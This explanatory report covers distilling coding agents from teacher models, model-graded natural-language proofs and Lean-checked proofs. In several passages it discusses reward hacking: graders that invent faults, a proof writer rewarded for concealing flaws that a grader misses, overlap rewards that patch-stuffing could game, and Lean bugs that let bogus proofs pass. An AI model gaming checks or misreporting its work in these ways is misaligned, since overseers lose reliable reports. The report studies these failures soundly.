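The main student, SERA-32B, started as Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Its teacher was GLM-4.6, which has 357 billion. The student learned from about 25,000 of the teacher's second attempts across 121 repositories. The researchers also trained a version with a smaller teacher, GLM-4.5-Air.

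The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified at two context lengths. Context length is the maximum amount of text an agent can work with at once, including the task, every file it opens and the output of every command.

| Teacher | Context (tokens) | Student | Teacher's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 32,000 | 49.5% | 60.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 64,000 | 54.2% | Not reported |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32,000 | 46.6% | 50.5% |
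| GLM-4.5-Air | 64,000 | 51.7% | 57.4% |

Qwen3-32B scored 24.4% before this training, so the student improved a lot, but it stayed below its teacher wherever both have a score. SERA-32B came within a point of GLM-4.5-Air at the shorter context, but its teacher was GLM-4.6, which was 11.3 points ahead.

The researchers did not require any overlap for SERA-32B's examples. They had already trained students on up to 7,400 examples with a minimum overlap of 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, and the scores differed by at most 2.9 points. Examples from the teacher's first attempts, which had no earlier patch to match, worked about as well. With only three runs per setting, the researchers could have missed a small effect.

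The content of the examples mattered much more. When the researchers removed the teacher's written reasoning from 4,200 examples, leaving only its actions, the student's score fell from 41% to 23%, though the 23% comes from a single run. This fits their view that the student was mostly learning how to work.

Correct code may still matter for training. The researchers did not sort their examples by whether the code worked, and a minimum overlap of 1 doesn't ensure that it did, because an exact copy of a wrong first patch is also wrong. They report a very high correlation between overlap and test results across 1,036 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified. But each evaluation covers a whole set of tasks, so the correlation shows that models with more overlap tend to solve more tasks, not how well overlap separates right patches from wrong ones on a single task. The reference patches in those evaluations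 were also presumably the human fixes, whereas in training the reference is the teacher's own first attempt.

A comparison with test-checked data is more informative. SWE-smith is a method that plants bugs in working code and uses tests to confirm the teacher's repairs. With the same teacher, the same student and 4,776 examples each, the student scored 25.3% when trained on SWE-smith's data and 30.0% when trained on SERA's. In a comparison with BugPilot, another test-based method, SERA's data produced a score of 48.5% and BugPilot's produced 49.9%, with slightly fewer examples for SERA. These results show that examples made without tests can compete with examples that passed them, but they don't isolate the value of tests because the data sets also differ in their tasks.

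Shen and colleagues suspect that correctness becomes important once a student has learned to navigate code and carry out requests, but they could not afford experiments large enough to test this.

### Specialising in one repository

The student came closest to outperforming its teacher when it trained on a single repository. The researchers chose the three largest in SWE-bench Verified: Django, the symbolic mathematics library Sympy, and the documentation generator Sphinx. For each one, GLM-4.5-Air edited five versions of the code from different dates, and a separate student trained on 5,000 of the first attempts and 3,000 second attempts with an overlap of at least 0.5. Producing the examples and training the student cost about $1,300 per repository.

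| Repository | Tasks | Student, 32,000 tokens | Teacher, 32,000 tokens | Student, 64,000 tokens | Teacher, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 52.2% | 51.2% | 56.6% | 58.6% |
| Sympy | 75 | 51.1% | 48.9% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Sphinx | 44 | 37.1% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 48.9% |

At the shorter context, the student was ahead on Django and Sympy and behind on Sphinx. Each lead was about two tasks. Shen and colleagues have low confidence that the student matched its teacher, because the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. At the longer context, the teacher was ahead on all three.

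The benefit of specialising is more certain than the specialised student's lead over the teacher. On Django, a student trained only on general examples did not reach the teacher's score even with 16,000 examples, twice as many as the specialised student used. On Sympy, though, 10,000 general examples were enough to match the teacher's score of 48.9%.

The leads also depended indirectly on tests. The researchers tried keeping all the first attempts, removing patches longer than 40 lines, and removing both those patches and attempts whose commands returned long outputs. No single option was best for all three repositories, and the table shows the best benchmark score for each. Without filtering, the student scored 49.9% on Django and 46.7% on Sympy, below the teacher on both. Picking the best of three noisy results favours the student a little, and a company without tests for its code could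 not choose a filter this way.

### What the student could know that its teacher did not

Shen and colleagues attribute the result to where each model stores its knowledge of the code. The teacher rereads the repository at the start of every task, and what it reads takes up space in its context. The student has trained on thousands of sessions in the same repository, so some of that knowledge is in its parameters before it opens a file.

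This is possible without a correctness check because the repository supplies reliable information. When the teacher opens a file or runs a command, it gets the file's real contents or the command's real output. A session that ends in a bad patch can still show which files handle database queries in Django and how the project's functions work together. Across 8,000 sessions, the student learns from far more of the repository than the teacher can read during one task.

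The results at the longer context are consistent with this. Doubling the context raised the teacher's score by 7.4 points on Django and 7.1 on Sympy, as expected if the shorter context had limited it. The student gained 4.3 points on Django but lost 3.1 on Sympy. However, the researchers attribute the student's weaker results to its training, which never used contexts longer than 32,000 tokens, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

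Copying alone would not be enough either, because a student that matched its teacher's probabilities exactly would also copy its searches through the code. The student has to generalise, for example by going straight to a file that the teacher usually found only after looking in several wrong places. The filters may also have helped by removing sessions in which the teacher wasted space on long edits and outputs. The student would then have learned to use less space than its teacher, which is an advantage when the context is short. Counting how many files each model reads before its first edit would help to distinguish these explanations.

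All three repositories are public, and the student's base model had probably seen them. A teacher would start with less knowledge of private code, so specialising might help more there, but the researchers had no private repository with tests to measure this.

### How far this can go

Shen and colleagues expect a student's gains over its teacher to be modest and to level off. They think money would then be better spent on switching to a stronger teacher than on generating more examples. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger teacher to switch to, and the researchers say reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve those models further.

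The researchers also made a more optimistic projection by fitting a curve to the scores of general students taught by GLM-4.5-Air. The curve levels off at about 70%, far above the teacher's 50.5%, and by their cost estimates the student would match its teacher after roughly 100,000 examples. The largest run behind the curve used 16,000, and the researchers warn that the extrapolation is uncertain. It also holds only if more examples of the same kind keep helping, which conflicts with their suspicion that correctness eventually starts to matter.

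### Agents that did train on tests

If tests were what a student needed to overtake its teacher, agents trained with tests should do better against their teachers than SERA did. Three projects from 2026 used both a teacher and tests, but only one reports its teachers' scores.

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used two teachers, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6. The teachers tried each task several times, and the student learned only from attempts that passed the tests. The researchers also dropped tasks on which the teachers always passed or always failed. Dropping these tasks raised the student's score to 57.8%, from 54.2% with a random selection of passing attempts, so the tests were useful for finding tasks of the right difficulty as well as for removing wrong patches. Reinforcement learning on the tests then raised the 32-billion-parameter student's score to 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

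*SWE-Master* doesn't give either teacher's score. The teachers' successors, MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7, scored 68.4% and 66.2% with the same tools. *SERA* reports 60.8% for GLM-4.6, but that score can't be compared directly with the student's, because the student in *SWE-Master* had four times as much context and different tools. GLM-4.6 would probably score higher with more context, as GLM-4.5-Air did. The student also reached 70.8% when a grading model picked the best of eight attempts, but a fair comparison would give its teachers eight attempts too.

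This project also shows how a test-based reward can miss good work. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of the student's attempts ran out of time, turns or context before it submitted a patch, and they earned nothing. When Song and colleagues ran the tests on the unsubmitted work, they found that 24.3% of these attempts had resolved the issue. The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed. They fixed this by submitting whatever the student had written when it hit a limit, for half the usual reward.

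In *SWE-growth*, the student outperformed a deliberately weak teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, but not its main one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. After one round of training with the main teacher, it solved 20 tasks that neither that teacher nor the untrained student had solved. Some of these may be luck, since the trained student solved 65 tasks that its untrained version had not, but failed 44 that the untrained version had solved. The lead over the weak teacher is less impressive than it looks, because the untrained student was already three tasks ahead. Liang and colleagues chose that teacher because it was weaker overall but could still solve some tasks that the student could not.

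Stronger teachers didn't help much in that project. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 51.2%, but its student scored only 31.1%, slightly less than the main teacher's student. A teacher's repair can pass the tests and still be hard for a much smaller model to learn from.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a 30-billion-parameter model from the chip company Nvidia in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. The model first imitated examples of agents at work from Qwen3-Coder-480B and examples of code repair from DeepSeek-V3.2. It later learned from three of its own earlier versions, none of which specialised in software engineering, and then went through reinforcement learning, first with a grading model and then with tests. It scored 50.2% on SWE-bench Verified, hardly more than the 49.9% that imitation alone had given in a preliminary study. The paper gives no score for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Song and colleagues report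 73.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Their set-up was different, but the gap is too wide for the student to have plausibly passed DeepSeek-V3.2.

The next table shows these results beside SERA's. The two *SWE-growth* rows use SWE-bench Pro and the others use SWE-bench Verified, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Student | Teacher | Checks used in training | Student's score | Teacher's score | Did the student pass its teacher? |
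|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA-32B | GLM-4.6 | None | 49.5% | 60.8% | No |
| SERA specialised in Django | GLM-4.5-Air | Overlap, for some examples | 52.2% | 51.2% | About level |
| SWE-Master | MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6 | Tests | 61.4% | Not reported | Unknown |
| SWE-growth | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Tests | 31.7% | 38.5% | No |
| SWE-growth, weak teacher | Qwen3.5-9B | Tests | 30.2% | 27.9% | Yes, but it started ahead |
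| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tests and a grading model | 50.2% | Not reported for Qwen | Unknown for Qwen; almost certainly not for DeepSeek |

None of these projects shows a student overtaking a teacher that was clearly better to begin with. Tests can still help, since reinforcement learning on them added 3.6 points to SWE-Master's score after imitation training. But most of these students are much smaller than their teachers, and the tests of bug fixes miss many mistakes.

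Nemotron-Cascade 2 did catch up with a larger teacher in contest programming, where problems state exactly what a program must do. The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the example solutions, and the researchers kept only correct ones wherever a problem had tests. For reinforcement learning, they removed every problem the teacher solved in all eight attempts, which left 3,500 hard problems with strong tests. The student scored 87.2% on LiveCodeBench and the teacher 87.0%, although the teacher stayed a few points ahead on medium-difficulty problems from another benchmark. Better tests are a plausible reason for the contrast with bug fixing. Another is the amount of training data, since the student learned from about 4.2 million contest solutions but only about half a million software engineering examples.

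### Reinforcement learning with a grader

If further progress does need reinforcement learning, repositories without tests will need another source of rewards. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read an agent's whole attempt and estimate the probability that it had resolved the issue. They compared rewards from tests, from this grader, and from both together.

Training with tests alone brought the agent to 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and training with both tests and the grader brought it to 54.8%. With the grader alone, the agent improved quickly at first, because the grader could distinguish better attempts from worse ones where the tests would have failed them all. Later the agent improved less, probably because the grader's mistakes started to matter.

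Shum and colleagues compared two graders that were almost equally good at picking the best of several finished attempts. Training was steady with the first grader but collapsed with the second, which often gave wrong patches high scores and right patches low ones. A grader with these faults can still pick a winner, because only the top-scoring patch has to be right, but reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt.

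Even the good grader depended on tests, because the researchers had used test results to label the attempts it learned from. But it could apply what it learned to repositories without tests.

Shen and colleagues suggest line overlap as another easy-to-compute stand-in for correctness, but they did not use it as a reward. The formula ignores extra lines, so a student rewarded for overlap could raise its score by putting several versions of a change into one patch, whether or not the resulting program worked.

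## Proofs in ordinary language, graded by a model

Crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct. But the method is wrong and would turn 46/64 into 4/4. A checker that compares only final answers cannot distinguish this trick from a proper calculation.

Many mathematical tasks ask for a proof, so they have no final answer to compare. One classic exercise is to prove that, at any party, the number of guests who shook hands an odd number of times is even. The exercise states the conclusion, so a grader can mark only the argument. One correct proof is that each handshake adds two to the sum of all the guests' counts, so the sum is even, whereas an odd number of odd counts would make it odd. The grader has to judge whether each step follows and whether anything is missing. A proof-checking program can do this only after someone translates the argument into a formal language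 such as Lean, so most written proofs still need a person or a language model to read them.

Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and approve proofs with obvious flaws. They instead trained DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, using grades for whole proofs.

### Learning to grade from experts

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof and had an earlier DeepSeek model write candidate proofs. Its first drafts tended to be short and full of errors, so the researchers had the model revise them several times. Mathematicians then scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0.

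A grading model learned from these scores by reinforcement learning. For each proof it wrote an analysis of the faults, followed by a score, and earned

F × (1 − |s′ − s|)

Here, s is the experts' score, s′ is the grader's, and F is 1 if the analysis follows the required format and 0 otherwise. A grader that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 earns half the full reward.

This reward has a loophole. A grader can correctly give a flawed proof 0, justify the score with a fault that doesn't exist, and still earn full marks. To close it, experts also scored the quality of the grader's analyses, and the researchers trained a second grader on those scores. The second grader checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. Its verdict, M, then became part of the first grader's reward:

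F × (1 − |s′ − s|) × M

On proofs set aside for validation, the average quality of the first grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The second grader measured this improvement after supplying part of the reward, so some of the rise may reflect the first grader learning what the second one accepts.

### Training the proof writer

The grader's score could now serve as the reward for a model that writes proofs. When the researchers asked this writer to judge its own proof straight after writing it, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore made the writer follow each proof with an analysis and a score of its own, and rewarded both parts:

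F × [0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) × M]

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's score for it, and M is the quality of the writer's analysis. The table gives the rewards when the format is correct and M is 1.

| Grader's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
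| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The writer gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and the highest for repairing it before submitting the proof, but only if the grader can find the flaw. If the grader misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof 1, the writer's reward is 0.76 if it reports the flaw and 1 if it says nothing.

The writer started as a copy of the grader. After each round of training, the researchers combined both skills in one model, and the next round's grader started from that model.

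### Labelling harder proofs without people

As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed more time to label its proofs. The researchers gradually automated the labelling:

1. The grader reads each new proof several times, independently.
2. When a reading reports a fault, the second grader examines the report several times. The report counts if a majority of these checks confirm it.
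3. If enough confirmed reports give the proof the lowest score that any reading gave it, that score becomes its label. If no reading produces a confirmed fault, the proof is labelled 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figure.

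The procedure relies on a reported fault being easier to check than to find, and later work supports this. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had one model judge whole research-level proofs and also judge whether particular alleged faults in such proofs were serious. They measured how often the model would rank a randomly chosen bad case as more suspect than a good one, where guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on alleged faults.

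The second grader can reject faults that the first grader invented, but it has nothing to examine when the first grader misses a real one. A flawed proof that passes every reading gets a label of 1 without reaching an expert, and the next grader learns from that label.

### Who the teacher was, and who graded the results

DeepSeekMath-V2 learned from the experts' labels and from proofs that earlier versions of itself had written and graded. It had no stronger model as a teacher. The experts had to recognise good proofs but not write them, so their ability to solve the problems did not limit the model.

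| Test | Result | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, with partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a North American contest for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and competitive with it on the harder half | Experts |
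| 91 problems at the level of China's high-school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own grader |
| 31 problems shortlisted for IMO 2024 | Proofs improved with repeated revision | Its own grader |
| Quality of the grader's analyses | Up from 0.85 to 0.96 | Its own second grader |

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini on the 91 problems is the weakest of these results, because DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained against the grader used in the comparison and the other two models were not. The expert-graded results don't have this problem.

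The results on the three contests also depended on a lot of computing. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. The contest scores show that a model trained with a model's grades as its reward can reach this level. But Shao and colleagues don't report how the original model would have done with the same search, so it's unclear how much of the success came from training.

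### What 64 readings would catch

The search and the automatic labels rest on the same premise, that a proof is probably right if many readings find nothing wrong with it. Suppose a proof has a subtle fault that each reading has a 10% chance of finding. If the readings are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is

0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0012

They would therefore catch the fault 99.9% of the time, compared with 57% for eight readings, so even a poor reader becomes reliable with enough readings.

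A majority vote would lose this advantage, since only about six of the 64 readings would report the fault. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that majority voting hardly improved a grader, while rejecting a proof after any reported fault improved it steadily. But if each reading has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a fault in a correct proof, the stricter rule would reject 47% of correct proofs after 64 readings, so it matters that something checks the reports.

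The calculation also assumes that the reader has the same 10% chance of finding the fault in every faulty proof. Suppose instead that it has a 50% chance in one faulty proof out of five and no chance in the other four. The average is still 10%, but 64 readings now catch only 20% of faulty proofs instead of 99.9%, and more readings by the same model won't catch the rest.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) derives the limit that a blind spot puts on the share of accepted proofs that are right. If the reader never rejects a right proof, the earlier formula gives this limit when T is 1 and F is the share of wrong proofs in which the reader never finds a fault, however many times it reads them. If half of all proofs are right and F is 5%, the limit is about 95%. On problems so hard that only 2% of proofs are right, the same blind spot lowers the limit to 29%.

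Repeated readings can become less useful even when the reader has no complete blind spot, because the faulty proofs that pass the early readings are the ones whose errors it finds hardest to catch. In an example Han calculates, half the proofs are right, a reading misses 30% of the wrong ones on average, and the readings' errors are moderately correlated. After ten readings, 1.8% of the proofs that pass are wrong, about 3,000 times the share if the readings were independent.

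### Evidence of shared blind spots

*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) provides data to test the premise on real proofs. A model graded answers to university textbook problems, reading each answer eight times alongside a reference solution. Experts then labelled 600 of the answers without seeing the model's verdicts. The percentages below are weighted to represent all the answers.

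| Readings that found no fault | Share of all answers | Answers with a substantive error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 76.4% |
| 0 of 8 | 31.8% | 96.4% |

Passing all eight readings is good evidence that an answer is correct, but about one in 13 of the answers that passed was still wrong. The table also shows that the readings were far from independent. About half of all the answers were wrong. All eight readings found fault with 61% of those, and none found fault with 6%. If the readings were independent, each would have to catch about 94% of wrong answers for all eight to catch 61%, and fewer than one wrong answer in a billion would then pass all eight.

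The experts could be wrong too. Two of them agreed on 89.4% of the answers that both labelled, and a third settled the disagreements. In the row for seven clean readings, most answers were right despite having one objection, so objections need checking.

Using models from different companies should help, because they are less likely to miss the same faults, but their errors can still overlap. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had open models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google grade 1,000 olympiad solutions against reference proofs. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the solutions that all three models passed. Grayzel's figures imply that the three models separately accepted about 10%, 18% and 28% of the wrong solutions. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong solution about 0.5% of the time,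 but they did so about 7% of the time. Some of these solutions were probably borderline, because the pass mark was 6 out of 7 and a solution that deserved 5 counted as wrong.

A model that grades its own work is likely to do even worse. Han cites a study in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, although they caught the same errors when someone else presented them. DeepSeekMath-V2's proof writer started as a copy of its grader, so the two may well miss the same errors.

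*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) works out how this would affect a student. Suppose 30% of a student's proofs are wrong, and a fixed grader catches two-thirds of them. Training can remove the errors that the grader catches, which affect 20% of all proofs, but the grades don't penalize the other 10%. Once the caught errors are gone, the grader accepts everything the student writes, including the 10% that is still wrong. This is a prediction rather than an observation, and it assumes that learning to avoid the errors the grader catches doesn't also reduce the ones it misses. It may also be too optimistic, because training can make an error more common if the grader reliably accepts it.

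Repeated attempts at one problem may not average out the grader's mistakes. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured this for programs that check final answers. The checker's errors on attempts at the same problem were so strongly correlated that eight attempts gave about as much information about them as 1.7 independent attempts would. Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for proof graders.

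### How graders compare with people

A grader's agreement with experts depends heavily on whether it has a correct proof to compare with. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the 2025 US olympiad, and two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical grades and 0 means no better than chance. A grade four points off counts 16 times as much against agreement as a grade one point off.

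The two experts reached 0.76 and were within one point of each other on 85% of the solutions. In the main comparison, every model stayed below 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. Grading without these aids matters more for new mathematics, where no reference solution exists, and DeepSeekMath-V2's grader also has to work this way.

Training improved a grader, but it still needed a reference. Ospanov and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion parameters on synthetic flawed proofs. Its agreement with experts rose from 0.36 to 0.47 when it had the reference material, and from −0.11 to 0.06, still close to chance, when it did not.

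The study has only six problems. People designed its errors to be hard to spot, so models may do better on ordinary mistakes. Deciding whether a proof passes is also easier than awarding partial credit. In Grayzel's test, which used reference proofs, the best single model matched the human pass-or-fail decision on 87% of the 1,000 solutions, while failing every solution would have matched 66%.

Grayzel also found that cheap graders did about as well as expensive ones on these decisions. The cheapest cost $0.0016 per solution, compared with $0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7. At those prices, the 80,000 verdicts in the training example near the start of this report would cost $128 with the cheapest grader and about $13,000 with Opus. With 64 readings per proof, they would cost about $8,000 and $830,000. The cheap graders may need the reference proof to do this well, because Grayzel cites another study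 in which cheap models were about 10% less accurate than leading ones without it.

Expert labels can also be wrong, and strong graders have begun to find the errors. Huang and colleagues developed a procedure in which a model reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof if it finds an error in any reading. With GPT-5-mini as the reader, the procedure raised the share of flawed olympiad proofs caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 85%. The researchers then examined cases in which the procedure had rejected proofs that humans had labeled correct.

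| Grader | Cases examined | Critical error that the labels missed | Minor error | Invented fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Most of the stronger models' apparent false alarms were real errors, while most of the weaker model's were errors it had made up. The sample is small and the researchers judged the cases themselves, but the result suggests that a single expert's label is no longer a clearly better standard than the strongest models' grades. Comparing a student model with its teacher would require several experts per proof, with time to examine the faults that models report.

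### Proofs at the research level

Research proofs are longer than contest proofs and draw on specialist results that a grader may not have learned. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested graders on 21 AI-written proofs for First Proof, a set of research questions posed by mathematicians. Experts had found 11 valid and 10 flawed. Sun ran three ordinary grading methods three times each, and all of them accepted the same flawed proof every time. That proof presented false claims in a convincing technical form. The repeated error suggests that these methods have a systematic weakness.

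Sun's stricter method made the model write out every step in detail and justify each outside theorem it used. It rejected all ten flawed proofs, but it also failed to verify three of the valid ones. One of these failed because certain diagonal entries of a matrix might be zero, a case that specialists exclude by convention. The strict method judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, the same number as a model that read one sentence at a time. It had one fewer false positive and one more false negative, which is often preferable when right answers are rare.

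Nie and colleagues built OSVerify, a system in which one model searches the whole proof and smaller parts of it for possible faults, and another judges each alleged fault separately. They compared it with repeated readings of the whole proof, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. Both methods used gpt-oss-120b. They chose this model because it is weaker than the leading ones, to imitate problems beyond a grader's ability.

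| Method | Flawed contest proofs rejected | Flawed research proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 readings of the whole proof | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify after training the model that judges faults | 89.6% | 62.3% |

The gains from whole-proof readings levelled off well before 64 readings. Training the fault-judging model helped a lot on contest proofs but only a little on research proofs, which were not part of its training. Even the best version accepted about 38% of the flawed research proofs. If one candidate proof in ten were right, only about 22% of the proofs it accepted would be right. The researchers chose the rejection thresholds on the test proofs themselves, so results on new proofs could be somewhat worse.

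When run with stronger models, OSVerify has found errors that other AI reviews missed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that it found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, each about a central mathematical problem. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, OSVerify found a major error in a proof, and GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof. Three further AI reviews found nothing wrong with the new version, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

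The third case is a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of checks by models from Anthropic and OpenAI found no error in an early draft. OSVerify found one, which human readers had also missed, and the final paper proved the conjecture. The models could have missed the error by chance rather than through a shared weakness, since twelve independent checks, each with a 10% chance of finding it, would all miss it 28% of the time. These cases are successes that somebody chose to report, so they don't show how often OSVerify misses an error or raises a false alarm.

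People check research proofs slowly and unevenly. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews what people had established about ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. By 10 September, other researchers had reused the central mechanism of one proof. For a second, they had confirmed that a well-known conjecture was false, but had not reproduced OpenAI's stronger result about an infinite family of cases. For a third, the follow-up work dealt with a related question and did not check the main argument. A student model that writes research proofs could therefore wait weeks for a partial verdict from experts, while a grading model would return thousands of less reliable verdicts in that time.

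## Proofs checked by machine

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, with a program that checks them. The program checks only whether each step follows from the rules of logic, so it avoids the blind spots that limit models as graders of ordinary-language proofs. But somebody has to write the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean, which used to be too laborious for most research mathematics. AI models can now do much of this translation, so the harder problem is often making sure the formal theorem means what people intended.

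### A small theorem in Lean

This complete Lean theorem says that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement. "Nat" means the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and ∃ means "there is". The second line is the assumption that a is twice some number k and b is twice some number m. The third line is the conclusion that a + b is twice some number n.

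The last three lines are the proof. The first two name the numbers k and m, and the third gives k + m as the number n. The word "omega" runs a built-in arithmetic procedure, which confirms that 2k + 2m equals 2(k + m). If the last line gave k + k instead, the procedure would fail, and Lean would reject the proof and point to that line.

Instructions like these are called tactics. Kim and Yun (2026) explain in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* that Lean expands the tactics into a fully detailed proof, and a program called the kernel then checks that this proof establishes the theorem. The kernel is small compared with the rest of Lean. Even a long, complicated or faulty tactic can't let a false theorem through, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

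Proof checking also depends on the software around the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear checked in Lean. For important results, people can run a second, independently written checker, which is unlikely to have the same bug.

### A reward that needs no teacher

The result of Lean's check on a proof can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. A developer then needs theorem statements but no proofs, and any proof that Lean accepts earns the same reward, even one that no teacher would have written.

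AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, made this approach famous in 2024. A language model translated ordinary mathematics problems into millions of formal statements, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them. People translated that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of the six. A separate system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal, but some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in total.

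Even a nearly perfect checker doesn't ensure that a model learns to prove new theorems. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 9,600 formal statements, with 32 attempts at each. Standard reinforcement learning raised the model's score on unfamiliar theorems when it had up to 16 attempts, but with several hundred attempts it did worse than the original model.

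They traced this to rare proofs. If a model proves a theorem once in 512 tries on average, it has a 63% chance of proving it at least once in 512 tries. Making correct proofs 20% more probable would raise this to 70%. For a theorem that the model proves half the time, the same increase makes no visible difference at 512 tries. To improve results with many tries, training therefore has to make rare correct proofs more probable, but the standard method mostly did this for correct proofs that were already common.

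He and colleagues changed the reward for a correct proof to

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G

where G is the number of attempts and the rank rises from the model's most probable attempt to its least probable. A correct proof that the model was likely to write earns about 0.75, and a very unlikely one earns 1. Wrong proofs still earn nothing. During one pass through the 9,600 statements, the original model proved 7,707, the model with standard training 7,860, and the best model with the new reward 8,065.

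Training can also give credit for parts of a failed proof, because Lean reports where the first error occurs. Kim and Yun gave the tactics before that error a different reward from those after it. This can provide a training signal even when every attempt in a group fails. On MiniF2F, a benchmark of contest problems, the method raised the scores of two models by 0.6 to 2.5 points. On ProofNet, which uses university mathematics, the changes ranged from −0.1 to +1.4 points.

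The modest gains may be due to valid steps that contribute little to the proof. For example, a model can correctly prove that 3 is greater than 2 in the middle of a proof about prime numbers, and Lean will report no error in that step. Partial credit shows that a step is valid, but not that it helps complete the proof.

Lean checks during training can also give wrong results. Kim and Yun stopped each check after 15 seconds, so a correct but slow proof could count as a failure. False positives are rarer, but models have found some. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a tactic report success without producing a kernel-checked proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. A developer who used such a version to reward a model would be training it to trigger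 the bug.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the enormous theorem

By 2026, AI agents could write formal proofs far larger than any contest problem requires. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days, contains 29,511 theorems that build on one another. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally suggested priorities.

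Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* attributes the eventual success to Prove2Me, a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which others. Agents could pick an unproved theorem, work on it separately and reuse what others had proved. They usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, which caught several false ones. Two external checkers then confirmed the finished proof.

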